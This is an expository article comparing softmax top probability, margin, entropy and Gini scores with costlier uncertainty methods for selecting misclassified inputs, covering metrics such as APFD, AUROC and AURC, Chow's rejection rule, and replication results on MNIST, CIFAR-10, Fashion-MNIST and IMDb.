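# Softmax probability and softmax entropy as baselines for selecting inputs by uncertainty

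## The scores, the selection tasks and how they are measured

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its final layer, the softmax layer, outputs a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. These probabilities also give a rough measure of uncertainty. A prediction of "cat" at 0.98 looks more reliable than one at 0.40 with "fox" at 0.38. Engineers use such measures to decide which inputs to check first, which predictions to pass to a person, and which examples to label for the next round of training.

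The reason to select inputs is that labelling a large set of images takes much more work than running a trained network on it. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that took more than 49,000 workers about nine years to label.

Researchers have proposed many uncertainty measures that use more than the softmax output, and most of them require far more computation. The plain softmax output is still used as the baseline to improve on. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) still describes the highest class probability as "the standard baseline selection function". Whether the extra computation produces a better ranking depends on the score, the task and the metric.

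### From logits to scores

Before the softmax, the network computes one raw number per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax exponentiates each logit z and divides by the sum over all classes:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For a network with three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Four common scores can be calculated from these probabilities.

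| Score | Formula | Value here | Uncertain when | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | largest pᵢ | 0.665 | low | maximum softmax probability (MSP), softmax response, least confidence; Vanilla Softmax for one minus this value |
| Margin | largest pᵢ minus second largest | 0.420 | low | prediction-confidence score |
| Softmax entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0.83 | high | predictive entropy |
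| Gini score | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.49 | high | DeepGini |

The entropy here uses the natural logarithm, so its maximum for three classes is log 3, about 1.10. The Gini score is the chance that two random draws from the softmax distribution give different classes. It is 0.5 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Feng and colleagues prove that the score peaks only when all classes have equal probability. They grant that entropy has the same property, but prefer the Gini score because it is easier to justify statistically and needs no logarithms. The top probability is the best possible score for avoiding errors if the softmax probabilities are the true ones, as Cattelan and Silva (2023) recall in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*.

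The four scores mostly rank outputs in the same order. Feng and colleagues illustrate their Gini score with the outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), whose Gini scores fall from 0.64 to 0.34, and the other three scores give the same order. With only two classes the order is always the same, because each score depends only on the top probability. With three or more classes it can differ. For example, the margin is 0.01 for (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and 0.17 for (0.45, 0.28, 0.27), so the margin ranks the first output as more uncertain, while top probability, entropy and Gini score rank the second as more uncertain.

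### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, so more training examples will not remove it. For example, a handwritten digit may look so much like both a 4 and a 9 that people disagree about which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A digit classifier trained only on sevens without a crossbar would have this kind of uncertainty about a crossed seven, and training it on a few hundred crossed sevens would remove it.

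A single softmax output does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 could come from either, and epistemic uncertainty may not affect the output at all. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate this with a sketch of a two-class network that fits its training data within a narrow range. Outside that range the fitted function keeps rising, so a point far from all the data gets class 1 with probability 1. Although the sketch is idealised and does not show how often such points occur among the inputs people need to rank, it is the main argument for going beyond the softmax output.

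### The costlier alternatives

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network T times and average the results. The spread between runs indicates uncertainty. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining, but each input requires T forward passes instead of one. The passes can run in parallel if the hardware allows. *Calibrated and uncertain?*, a 2025 comparison of uncertainty estimates for two-class models, used 200 passes and reported no significant change with 50 or 500.

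Deep ensembles use several networks instead of one. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains M networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. The recommended M of 5 requires five training runs and five forward passes per input.

Either method supplies a set of predictions for one input, from which one can compute the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write it as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and call the resulting selection rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. If two networks output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average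 is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy 0.693. Each prediction has entropy 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. If both networks had output (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same but the mutual information would be zero. The subtraction thus removes the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and leaves the epistemic part, but it requires running every pass or network in the set.

Another family of methods measures how far an input lies from the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) models each class as a Gaussian over the features that the network computes just before its last layer. An input's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. The method needs no retraining. It takes one run over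 the training set to estimate the means and a shared covariance, then one forward pass and some matrix arithmetic per input. The full version takes more computation because it also perturbs the input and combines several layers.

Surprise adequacy, introduced by Kim and colleagues (2018) in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, applies the same idea to software testing. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) explain its distance-based form in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*. The score is the distance from the input to the nearest training example with the same predicted class, divided by the distance from that example to the nearest example of any other class. Scoring each input takes one forward pass plus a search through the stored features of the training set.

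A trained confidence module is a second model that takes the classifier's internal features and learns from held-out labelled examples to predict whether the classifier is right. It adds a pass to the classifier's own, which takes little compute if the module is small. The labelled data and extra training are a larger burden, which Cattelan and Silva note can be demanding for a big module.

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, a replication of the DeepGini experiments, Weiss and Tonella (2022) timed how long several methods took to rank a test set of MNIST handwritten digits. The softmax scores took about 1 second, a Mahalanobis form of surprise adequacy 60 seconds, Monte Carlo dropout with 200 passes 221 seconds, and distance-based surprise adequacy 1,060 seconds. Waiting 18 minutes for a single test set would be acceptable if the ranking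 were clearly better, but such delays become a problem when new inputs arrive constantly or a user is waiting for the answer.

### Three uses of a ranking

Every score turns a pile of inputs into an ordered list, and the list can serve quite different ends.

In test prioritization, a team has many unlabelled inputs but only enough budget to label some of them. It wants to first label the inputs that the model gets wrong, to expose as many failures as possible. Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, collected 46 works on this task and found 14 different names for it, including fault detection, misclassification detection and failure prediction.

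Selective classification happens while the system is in use. The system outputs a prediction only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and a rejected input goes to a human specialist or to whatever procedure was in place before. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. The goal is a low selective risk without losing too much coverage.

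Active learning uses the list to choose which inputs to label and add to the training set. The measure is the accuracy of the retrained model for a given number of labels, not the number of errors found.

Test prioritization and selective classification are used to find errors, while active learning is used to find inputs whose labels will improve the next model. An input can suit one purpose and not the other. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is likely to be misclassified, so it should be tested early, but training on it teaches the network very little. Houlsby and colleagues object to plain entropy for this reason, citing toy problems in which it repeatedly selects points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions, where labels carry little information. They designed BALD to avoid this, but *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that BALD's target, uncertainty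 about the parameters, need not be uncertainty about the predictions that matter. Neither objection obviously applies to finding errors, since the goal is to catch them whether they come from ambiguous inputs or from what the model hasn't learned.

### Measuring how good a ranking is

For test prioritization the usual metric is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. Suppose there are n inputs, the model gets k of them wrong, and oᵢ is the position of the i-th failure in the queue. Then

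APFD = 1 − (Σ oᵢ) / (kn) + 1 / (2n)

If ten inputs include two failures, ranked at positions 1 and 3, the positions sum to 4 and kn is 2 × 10 = 20, so APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order gives about 0.50.

The maximum APFD is below 1 and depends on the failure rate. If two of ten inputs fail, the best possible order puts them at positions 1 and 2 and gives an APFD of 0.90, while putting both at the end gives 0.10. In general, the maximum for k failures among n inputs is 1 − k/(2n), so a model that fails on 30 per cent of its inputs cannot score above 0.85. Raw APFD values from datasets with different error rates are therefore hard to compare.

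AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so it is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of an error and a correct prediction. Only one pair is in the wrong order, because the correct prediction at position 2 comes before the error at position 3, so AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Machine-learning researchers use AUROC and software testers use APFD, but the two are always equal once APFD is rescaled so that its worst value is 0 and its best is 1.

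AUROC does not account for how many errors the classifier makes. That number matters in selective classification, where the usual metric is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. The predictions are sorted from most to least confident, and the error rate on the accepted inputs is measured after accepting the top one, then the top two, and so on. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes AURC as the average of those error rates. Lower is better. For the ten inputs, the error rate is 0 through the first seven, then 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10, which gives an AURC of 0.044. A random order would give 0.20 on average, the overall error rate.

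A single very confident error can raise AURC sharply, which affects comparisons between scores. If one of the two errors stays at the uncertain end of the list and the other moves to the most confident position, AUROC falls to 0.5, the level of a random order, but AURC rises to 0.30, well above the random 0.20. The confident error raises AURC this much because it counts towards the error rate at every later step. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found the same effect in real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout had a better AURC than a method with higher accuracy and higher AUROC, because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs,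 not just the accepted ones. Switching to that metric changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. A narrow lead in AURC is thus weak evidence that one score finds errors better than another.

AURC can also mislead when ensembles or dropout are compared with a single network. Averaging several predictions changes the predictions themselves, usually for the better, so a lower AURC may only mean that there were fewer errors to detect. Cattelan and Silva point to evidence that this accounts for much of the benefit of ensembles. Softmax scores from a single network are easier to compare with each other because the errors to detect are the same for every score.

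### Ranking and calibration

None of these metrics measures calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed accuracy. In a calibrated model, nine in ten predictions made with probability 0.9 are correct.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 0.99, 100 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.90, and that 90, 75 and 60 of them, respectively, are correct. Every probability is too high. At 0.95, for example, one prediction in four is wrong instead of the expected one in twenty. But the groups are still in the right order, with the most errors in the least confident group, so the overconfidence does not harm a team that tests or rejects the most uncertain inputs first. Conversely, a network that outputs a top probability of 0.80 for every prediction and is correct 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but that probability is useless for ranking and has an AUROC of 0.5.

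Overconfidence in a neural network harms selection by softmax score only when it is uneven enough to rank some errors above correct predictions. Better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking, and Cattelan and Silva cite several studies in which optimising for calibration made selective classification worse. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, however, a team cannot read a rejection threshold directly from them. To keep errors to at most 5 per cent, for example, it has to find the cut-off on labelled data.

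## What theory says about ranking errors by softmax output

The theoretical case for the top probability goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should withhold a prediction. Chow's rule assumes we know each input's true class probabilities. For a blurred digit, these are the shares of 4s and 9s among all digits that look exactly like it. A real network can only estimate them, so the rule describes the best case for softmax scores.

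### Chow's rule

Let ηₖ(x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class k. A classifier that predicts class k is wrong with probability 1 − ηₖ(x). Predicting the likeliest class makes this as small as possible, which leaves a chance of error of

e(x) = 1 − maxₖ ηₖ(x)

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The expected loss from answering is e(x), so the classifier should reject x when e(x) is at least c, or equivalently when the highest true probability is at most 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form for any number of classes. If c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only when the highest probability is above 0.8. If the softmax output equals the true probabilities, the classifier can apply the rule using only its top softmax probability.

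The cost c can be hard to set. A hospital, for example, may not know how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than an unanswered one. It may be easier to fix an acceptable error rate and accept as many inputs as possible, or to fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that the solution to both problems, as to Chow's, is to rank the inputs by their chance of error and reject those above a cut-off, which differs between the problems.

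This order is the best one, by an exchange argument. When m inputs from a pool can be tested, the expected number of failures is the sum of e(x) over the tested inputs. If input a is tested and input b is not, but b has a higher chance of error, then replacing a with b raises the expected number of failures by e(b) − e(a). Once no such swap remains, the tested inputs are the m with the highest chances of error, which are the m with the lowest top probabilities. For example, inputs with top probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55 have chances of error of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.45. Testing the first and third yields 0.50 failures on average, and replacing the first with the second raises this to 0.75.

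The same order is best for every m, so a team need not know in advance how many inputs it will select. The order is also best for selective classification, because rejecting the most errors leaves the fewest among the accepted inputs. It therefore minimizes the expected error rate at every coverage, as well as the expected AURC, which averages those error rates.

This argument covers any score computed from the input, including the disagreement within an ensemble or the distance to the training data. If the softmax probabilities are the true ones, no such score can rank errors better on average than the top probability, however much computation it takes. A method that uses more computation can improve the ranking only where the softmax output puts inputs in the wrong order.

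Even in this ideal case, the result holds only on average, so another order can do better by chance on a particular test set. The result also treats all errors as equally serious. If missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, ranking by expected loss is more appropriate, and that can depend on the whole distribution, not just its largest value.

### Why training pushes the output towards the true probabilities

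Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one training example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) explains that the average of this loss over the data equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the softmax output. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the output matches the true probabilities.

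Suppose 70 per cent of digits with a certain shape are 4s and the rest are 9s. A network that gives "4" a probability of 0.7 has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61 on them. The loss is 0.69 if the network gives 0.5, and 0.76 if it gives 0.9. Cross-entropy therefore penalises both too little and too much confidence, whereas accuracy is the same for 0.7 and 0.9.

This holds for the average over unlimited data. A real training set usually contains each image once, with one label, and the loss on that example is lowest when the network gives the label a probability of 1. The network can learn the 0.7 only from similar images with different labels. A large network can also memorise individual labels, which makes it overconfident. Cross-entropy is therefore a reason to expect roughly correct probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee them.

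### Why only the order matters

Ranking depends only on the order of the probabilities, so any increasing function of the true top probability works just as well as the probability itself. Xia and colleagues give the extreme example of raising it to the thousandth power, which turns 0.999 into 0.37 and 0.99 into 0.00004. These values would be wildly wrong as confidence estimates, but the ranking is still optimal.

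A single accept-or-reject decision requires even less, because the network only has to put each input on the correct side of a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 treats probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way, since both are above 0.8.

Small errors in the probabilities also have a limited effect. If the top probability is always within δ of the true chance that the prediction is correct, two inputs can be ranked in the wrong order only if their true chances differ by at most 2δ. At any coverage, the accuracy on accepted inputs is therefore at most 2δ below that of the ideal order. With δ = 0.05, the loss is at most ten percentage points, and it would be that large only if the errors combined in the most harmful way.

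### Two classes: one ranking

It takes only a few lines to prove that all four softmax scores give the same ranking when there are two classes. Let q be the top probability, which is at least 0.5, so the other class has probability 1 − q. The other three scores are then functions of q:

- Margin: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which rises with q.
- Gini score: 1 − q² − (1 − q)² = 2q(1 − q). Its slope is 2 − 4q, which is negative for q above 0.5, so the score falls as q rises.
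- Entropy: −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). Its slope is log((1 − q)/q), which is also negative for q above 0.5.

In a two-class task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, a higher top probability always means a larger margin, a lower Gini score and a lower entropy. All four scores therefore rank inputs in the same order and have the same APFD, AUROC and AURC. Any reported difference between them must come from rounding or the handling of ties.

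### More classes: where the scores disagree

With three or more classes, the top probability no longer determines the rest of the distribution. In a problem with 1,000 classes, a prediction with a top probability of 0.5 can have an entropy from 0.69, if one other class has the remaining half, to 4.15, if the other 999 classes share it equally. At a top probability of 0.99, the range is only 0.06 to 0.13, which leaves less room for the two scores to rank confident predictions differently.

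The table shows two pairs of outputs that the scores rank differently. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) uses the second pair to show that changing the score can reverse the order without changing any prediction.

| Output | Chance of error if the output is true | Top probability | Margin | Entropy | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.50, 0.49, 0.01, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
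| B: (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| C: (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| D: (0.55, 0.23, 0.22) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Output A is more likely to be wrong than output B, and both the top probability and the margin rank it as more uncertain. Entropy and the Gini score rank B as more uncertain because its remaining probability is spread over three classes. That spread is irrelevant to finding errors because a prediction is equally wrong whichever other class is correct. If a pool holds 100 inputs like A and 100 like B, and a team can test 100, it will find 50 failures on average if it selects inputs by top probability and 45 if it selects them by entropy.

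The margin is the only score that ranks outputs C and D in the wrong order. D is more likely to be an error, but the probability outside its top class is split between two classes, so its lead over the second class is larger.

Entropy and the Gini score are the best scores for tasks other than the usual one, in which the network predicts the likeliest class and every error counts equally. If the softmax output matches the true class probabilities, its entropy is the expected cross-entropy loss on that input, so ranking by entropy puts the inputs with the highest expected loss first. Under the same assumption, the Gini score is the chance of error for a classifier that draws its prediction at random from the softmax distribution. More generally, the expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the true probabilities plus their divergence from the network's output. *A Connection Between Learning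 to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses this relation to express the best rejection rule for cross-entropy in terms of the divergence.

In practice the differences between softmax scores are often small. Xia and colleagues left the other scores out of their main results because they behaved much like the top probability. Kuboyama compared top probability, entropy and margin on 10,000 test images for each of four networks, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Each score ranked first for at least one network on the metric that Traub and colleagues proposed. Under Chow's rule the top probability should perform best on average if the outputs are the true class probabilities, so either the outputs were not exact or chance decided the ranking where scores were close.

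A team would struggle to find out which score is best for its own model. Kuboyama's procedure labels images until the remaining labels could not change which score is best, and this took 68 to 91 per cent of the labels for these four networks. A statistical estimate would need fewer labels because it does not require certainty. But a team ranking inputs because labels are scarce will rarely have enough to choose between scores this close, so the top probability is a sensible default.

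### Why mutual information alone is a poor guide to errors

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout offer one more score, mutual information. Let p₁ to p_M be the outputs of M networks or passes for one input, and let p̄ be their average. The entropy H of the average then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The entropy of the networks' average output, H(p̄), is the sum of two parts. The first is the expected entropy, which is high when the individual networks spread their probability across classes. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each network's output from the average output, which equals the mutual information and is high when the outputs differ between networks. The formula follows from writing the divergence as Σₖ pₘₖ log pₘₖ − Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ. Averaged over the networks, the first sum becomes minus the expected entropy and the second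 becomes −H(p̄), so their difference is H(p̄) minus the expected entropy.

Ranking by the second part alone, the mutual information, ignores every error that comes from ambiguous inputs. If two networks both output (0.5, 0.5) for a digit, the mutual information is zero, although the prediction is no better than a coin toss. If they output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.20) for another digit, the average is (0.895, 0.105) and the mutual information is 0.06, so this digit ranks as more uncertain. But if the averaged probabilities are correct, its chance of error is only 0.105, compared with 0.5 for the first digit.

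Chow's rule applies to an ensemble just as it does to a single network. If the averaged probabilities are the true ones, the chance of error is one minus the largest of them, so the largest averaged probability is the best score for finding the ensemble's errors. This score already reflects disagreement between the networks, because averaging predictions that disagree lowers it. Mutual information is better suited to choosing data to label, which is what Houlsby and colleagues proposed it for.

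### What separates a real ranking from a perfect one

Real classifiers fall well short of a perfect ranking, in which every correct prediction comes before every error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) analyse this shortfall in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* With a perfect ranking, a classifier with overall accuracy a would be 100 per cent accurate on accepted inputs at any coverage c up to a. Above that coverage, it has to accept some errors, and its best possible accuracy is a/c. The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the classifier's actual accuracy at coverage c.

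The gap between a perfect ranking and the actual one has two parts. The first is between the perfect ranking and the best realistic one, which orders inputs by their true chance of being classified correctly. The second is between that realistic ranking and the actual one. Suppose a classifier has a 0.9 chance of being correct on half of its inputs and a 0.7 chance on the other half. At a coverage of 0.5, a perfect ranking would reach an accuracy of 1, accepting the easier half would give 0.9, and accepting inputs at random would give the overall accuracy of 0.8. A random ranking thus has a gap of 0.2, and a better score could remove only half of it.

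Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap measured on a test set by the sum of four terms:

- Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, because some labels are ambiguous.
- Approximation error measures how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs, which is 0.1 for the random ranking above.
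- Sampling error comes from measuring on a finite test set and shrinks with the square root of its size.

A fifth term covers imperfect training and distribution shift. Because the sum is an upper bound, the terms cannot be read as shares of the gap. They also affect one another, because a network that better approximates the true probabilities makes fewer mistakes and usually ranks them better.

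Only ranking error measures the accuracy lost to a poor order, although the score also affects label noise and approximation error by determining which inputs are accepted. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments suggest that the other terms matter a great deal. On two-moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the gap grew as they added noise that made the crescents overlap. On the CIFAR photographs, they used repeated human labels to identify images that people disagreed about, and found that label noise also lowered accuracy at a given coverage. With the language model Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the area of the gap over all coverages was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 for the noisiest. However, they sorted these questions by agreement between people and language models, so the noisiest quarter probably includes hard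 questions as well as ambiguous ones.

They also tested which remedies reduce the gap on CIFAR-100, using three networks of increasing size. They compared the plain top probability, as a baseline, with three remedies. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one fitted number to improve calibration, self-adaptive training revises the labels of uncertain examples during training, and a deep ensemble combines five networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis (Rabanser, 2025), gives the results, with the gap again measured as an area over all coverages. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and observed accuracy. Lower is better for both measures.

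| Network | Measure | Top probability | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
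| | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but hardly changed the gap. Theory predicts this, because temperature scaling leaves the order of the inputs nearly intact. Ensembles reduced the gap the most, though part of that improvement may come from better predictions rather than a better ranking.

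Replacing the small network with a single ResNet-18 reduced the gap from 0.086 to 0.033, and using five reduced it only to 0.026. On this dataset, a team with a weak classifier would gain far more from a better network than from a more elaborate score.

Rabanser and Papernot also checked whether the networks' internal features contain information about errors that is missing from the top probability. They trained a small second network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its features, and compared the squared error of these predictions with that of one minus the top probability. On CIFAR-10 the second network gained almost nothing over the course of training. It gained much more on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, where the top probability evidently left out useful information. Better calibration also lowers squared error, so the test does not measure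 ranking alone. But the gains remained after temperature scaling, so simple overconfidence is unlikely to explain all of them.

### The assumption behind the argument

The case for ranking by top probability depends on the softmax output being close to the true probabilities, or at least in the same order, on the inputs being ranked. The main danger is error in the softmax output that varies from input to input. A network may fit common kinds of images well and rare ones badly, and training choices can make this worse. Xia and colleagues found this for label smoothing, which trains the network on softened labels.

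Training also minimizes cross-entropy only over the training distribution, so the network has no reason to output sensible probabilities for inputs unlike those it was trained on. If an input belongs to a new class, the true probability of every known class is zero and any prediction is wrong, but the softmax probabilities of the known classes still sum to 1. *SCOD*, by Franc, Paplham and Prusa, shows that the best selection rule for a mix of familiar and new-class inputs needs two quantities: the chance of error among the known classes, and a measure of how likely the input is to come from outside them. The top probability estimates only the first, so Chow's rule justifies using it alone only when the inputs come from the known classes and the network's probabilities rank them roughly correctly by chance of error.

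## Replication experiments on test prioritization

Ranking inputs by top probability assumes that softmax outputs put them in roughly the right order. Software testers have checked this by running many ranking methods on the same networks and measuring how early the errors appear in each ranking. Their first experiments compared the Gini score with coverage, a very different approach.

### DeepGini against coverage

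Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. They prefer tests that run new lines, because these may reveal new faults. Neuron coverage applies the idea to neural networks. In its simplest form, an input covers a unit if the unit's output exceeds a threshold. Finer versions divide each unit's range of outputs during training into sections and count how many the inputs reach. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise adequacy values into buckets and counts how many the inputs fall into. A tester can rank inputs by how much each covers on its own, or repeatedly pick the input that adds the most coverage.

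Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini, their Gini score, with seven coverage criteria on four image datasets, with two networks per dataset. They rescaled APFD so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, with a small convolutional network, DeepGini scored 0.984, surprise coverage 0.658 and the best neuron coverage criterion 0.639. DeepGini took 0.45 seconds, while one of the finest-grained neuron criteria took more than nine hours and scored 0.599.

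Coverage did badly partly because it reaches its maximum after very few inputs. Under one criterion, 22 digits covered as much as the full set of 10,000, and under two others five digits were enough. No later input can add coverage, so the method has little basis for ordering the remaining 99 per cent.

These results show that the Gini score beats coverage, but not that it beats other softmax scores, because Feng and colleagues did not test top probability, margin or entropy. They also left out Monte Carlo dropout. Byun and colleagues had already ranked handwritten characters by softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and surprise adequacy, with APFD values between 88 and 94.8 per cent. They could not use softmax entropy in their second test case, a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line, because that network outputs distances and angles instead of class probabilities.

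### A replication with 39 methods

Weiss and Tonella repeated the DeepGini experiments with many more competing methods. They tested the four softmax scores, Monte Carlo dropout with 200 passes, 24 forms of neuron coverage and 10 methods based on surprise adequacy. They wrote their own code without consulting the original, so that they would not carry over any of its bugs.

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and IMDb, a set of film reviews that a transformer network classified as positive or negative. Each dataset had a nominal test set of ordinary inputs and a second test set with both ordinary and corrupted ones. The image corruptions included noise, blur and changes in brightness. The review corruptions imitated typing errors, wrong autocorrections and badly chosen synonyms.

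Training is partly random, so two networks with the same design can make different errors. Weiss and Tonella therefore trained 100 networks per dataset, or 32,200 in total across all datasets when counting those they retrained on selected inputs. They compared every pair of methods with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between two methods on each network, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other.

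39 methods form 741 pairs. If no method were better than any other, about 37 pairs would still differ significantly at the usual 5 per cent level. Weiss and Tonella corrected for this by multiplying every p-value by 741, the Bonferroni correction. They also measured effect size, because with many networks even a trivial difference can be significant.

### Why they replaced the adversarial inputs

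Feng and colleagues had made their test sets harder with adversarial inputs, which are ordinary images with small changes calculated to make the network misclassify them. Weiss and Tonella argue that such inputs give softmax scores an unfair advantage. Many attacks make the smallest change that produces an error, which leaves the correct class a close second.

For example, an attack might change an output of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.47, 0.51, 0.02). The prediction is now wrong, but the top probability has dropped from 0.90 to 0.51 and the margin from 0.82 to 0.04, so any softmax score will place this input near the front of the queue. The attack was designed to change the network's output, from which the scores are computed, whereas a blurred photograph or a misspelt review was not.

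Feng and colleagues reported an APFD of 0.991 for DeepGini on MNIST with adversarial inputs. Weiss and Tonella measured 87.80 per cent with corrupted inputs. Only the first figure is rescaled. Rescaling the second gives about 0.90, so the drop is closer to nine points than eleven. The networks also differed, so the choice of inputs may not explain the whole drop.

### The ranking results

The table gives the average APFD for each method, in per cent. The last row gives the highest value any order could reach. This value is approximate because it uses the accuracies Weiss and Tonella report for their retraining experiments.

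| Method | MNIST | MNIST corrupted | Fashion | Fashion corrupted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 corrupted | IMDb | IMDb corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 98.22 | 88.09 | 86.42 | 72.26 | 70.81 | 68.79 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| Gini score | 98.22 | 87.80 | 86.35 | 72.36 | 70.89 | 68.90 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| Entropy | 98.20 | 87.27 | 86.03 | 72.47 | 70.97 | 69.03 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
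| Margin | 98.21 | 88.61 | 86.28 | 71.80 | 70.55 | 68.47 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.35 | 90.59 | 83.71 | 73.07 | – | – | 60.38 | 56.56 |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 92.48 | 69.73 | 76.71 | 71.48 | 61.17 | 57.93 | 66.20 | 65.18 |
| Best of eight neuron coverage methods | 56.89 | 70.36 | 50.48 | 59.63 | 50.36 | 50.80 | 60.09 | 54.02 |
| Highest possible | 99.6 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 82.4 | 91.9 | 90.1 |

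The experiments replicated the main DeepGini result. The Gini score beat every form of coverage and surprise adequacy on all eight test sets, with very low p-values and large effect sizes. Neuron coverage was often no better than a random order.

However, the Gini score was no better than the other softmax scores. The differences among the Gini score, top probability and entropy were not significant, and the effect sizes were negligible. On IMDb, all four scores tie exactly, as they must with two classes. The largest gap is on corrupted MNIST, where the margin scores 1.34 points higher than entropy. On the other test sets, the best and worst softmax scores are less than 0.7 points apart.

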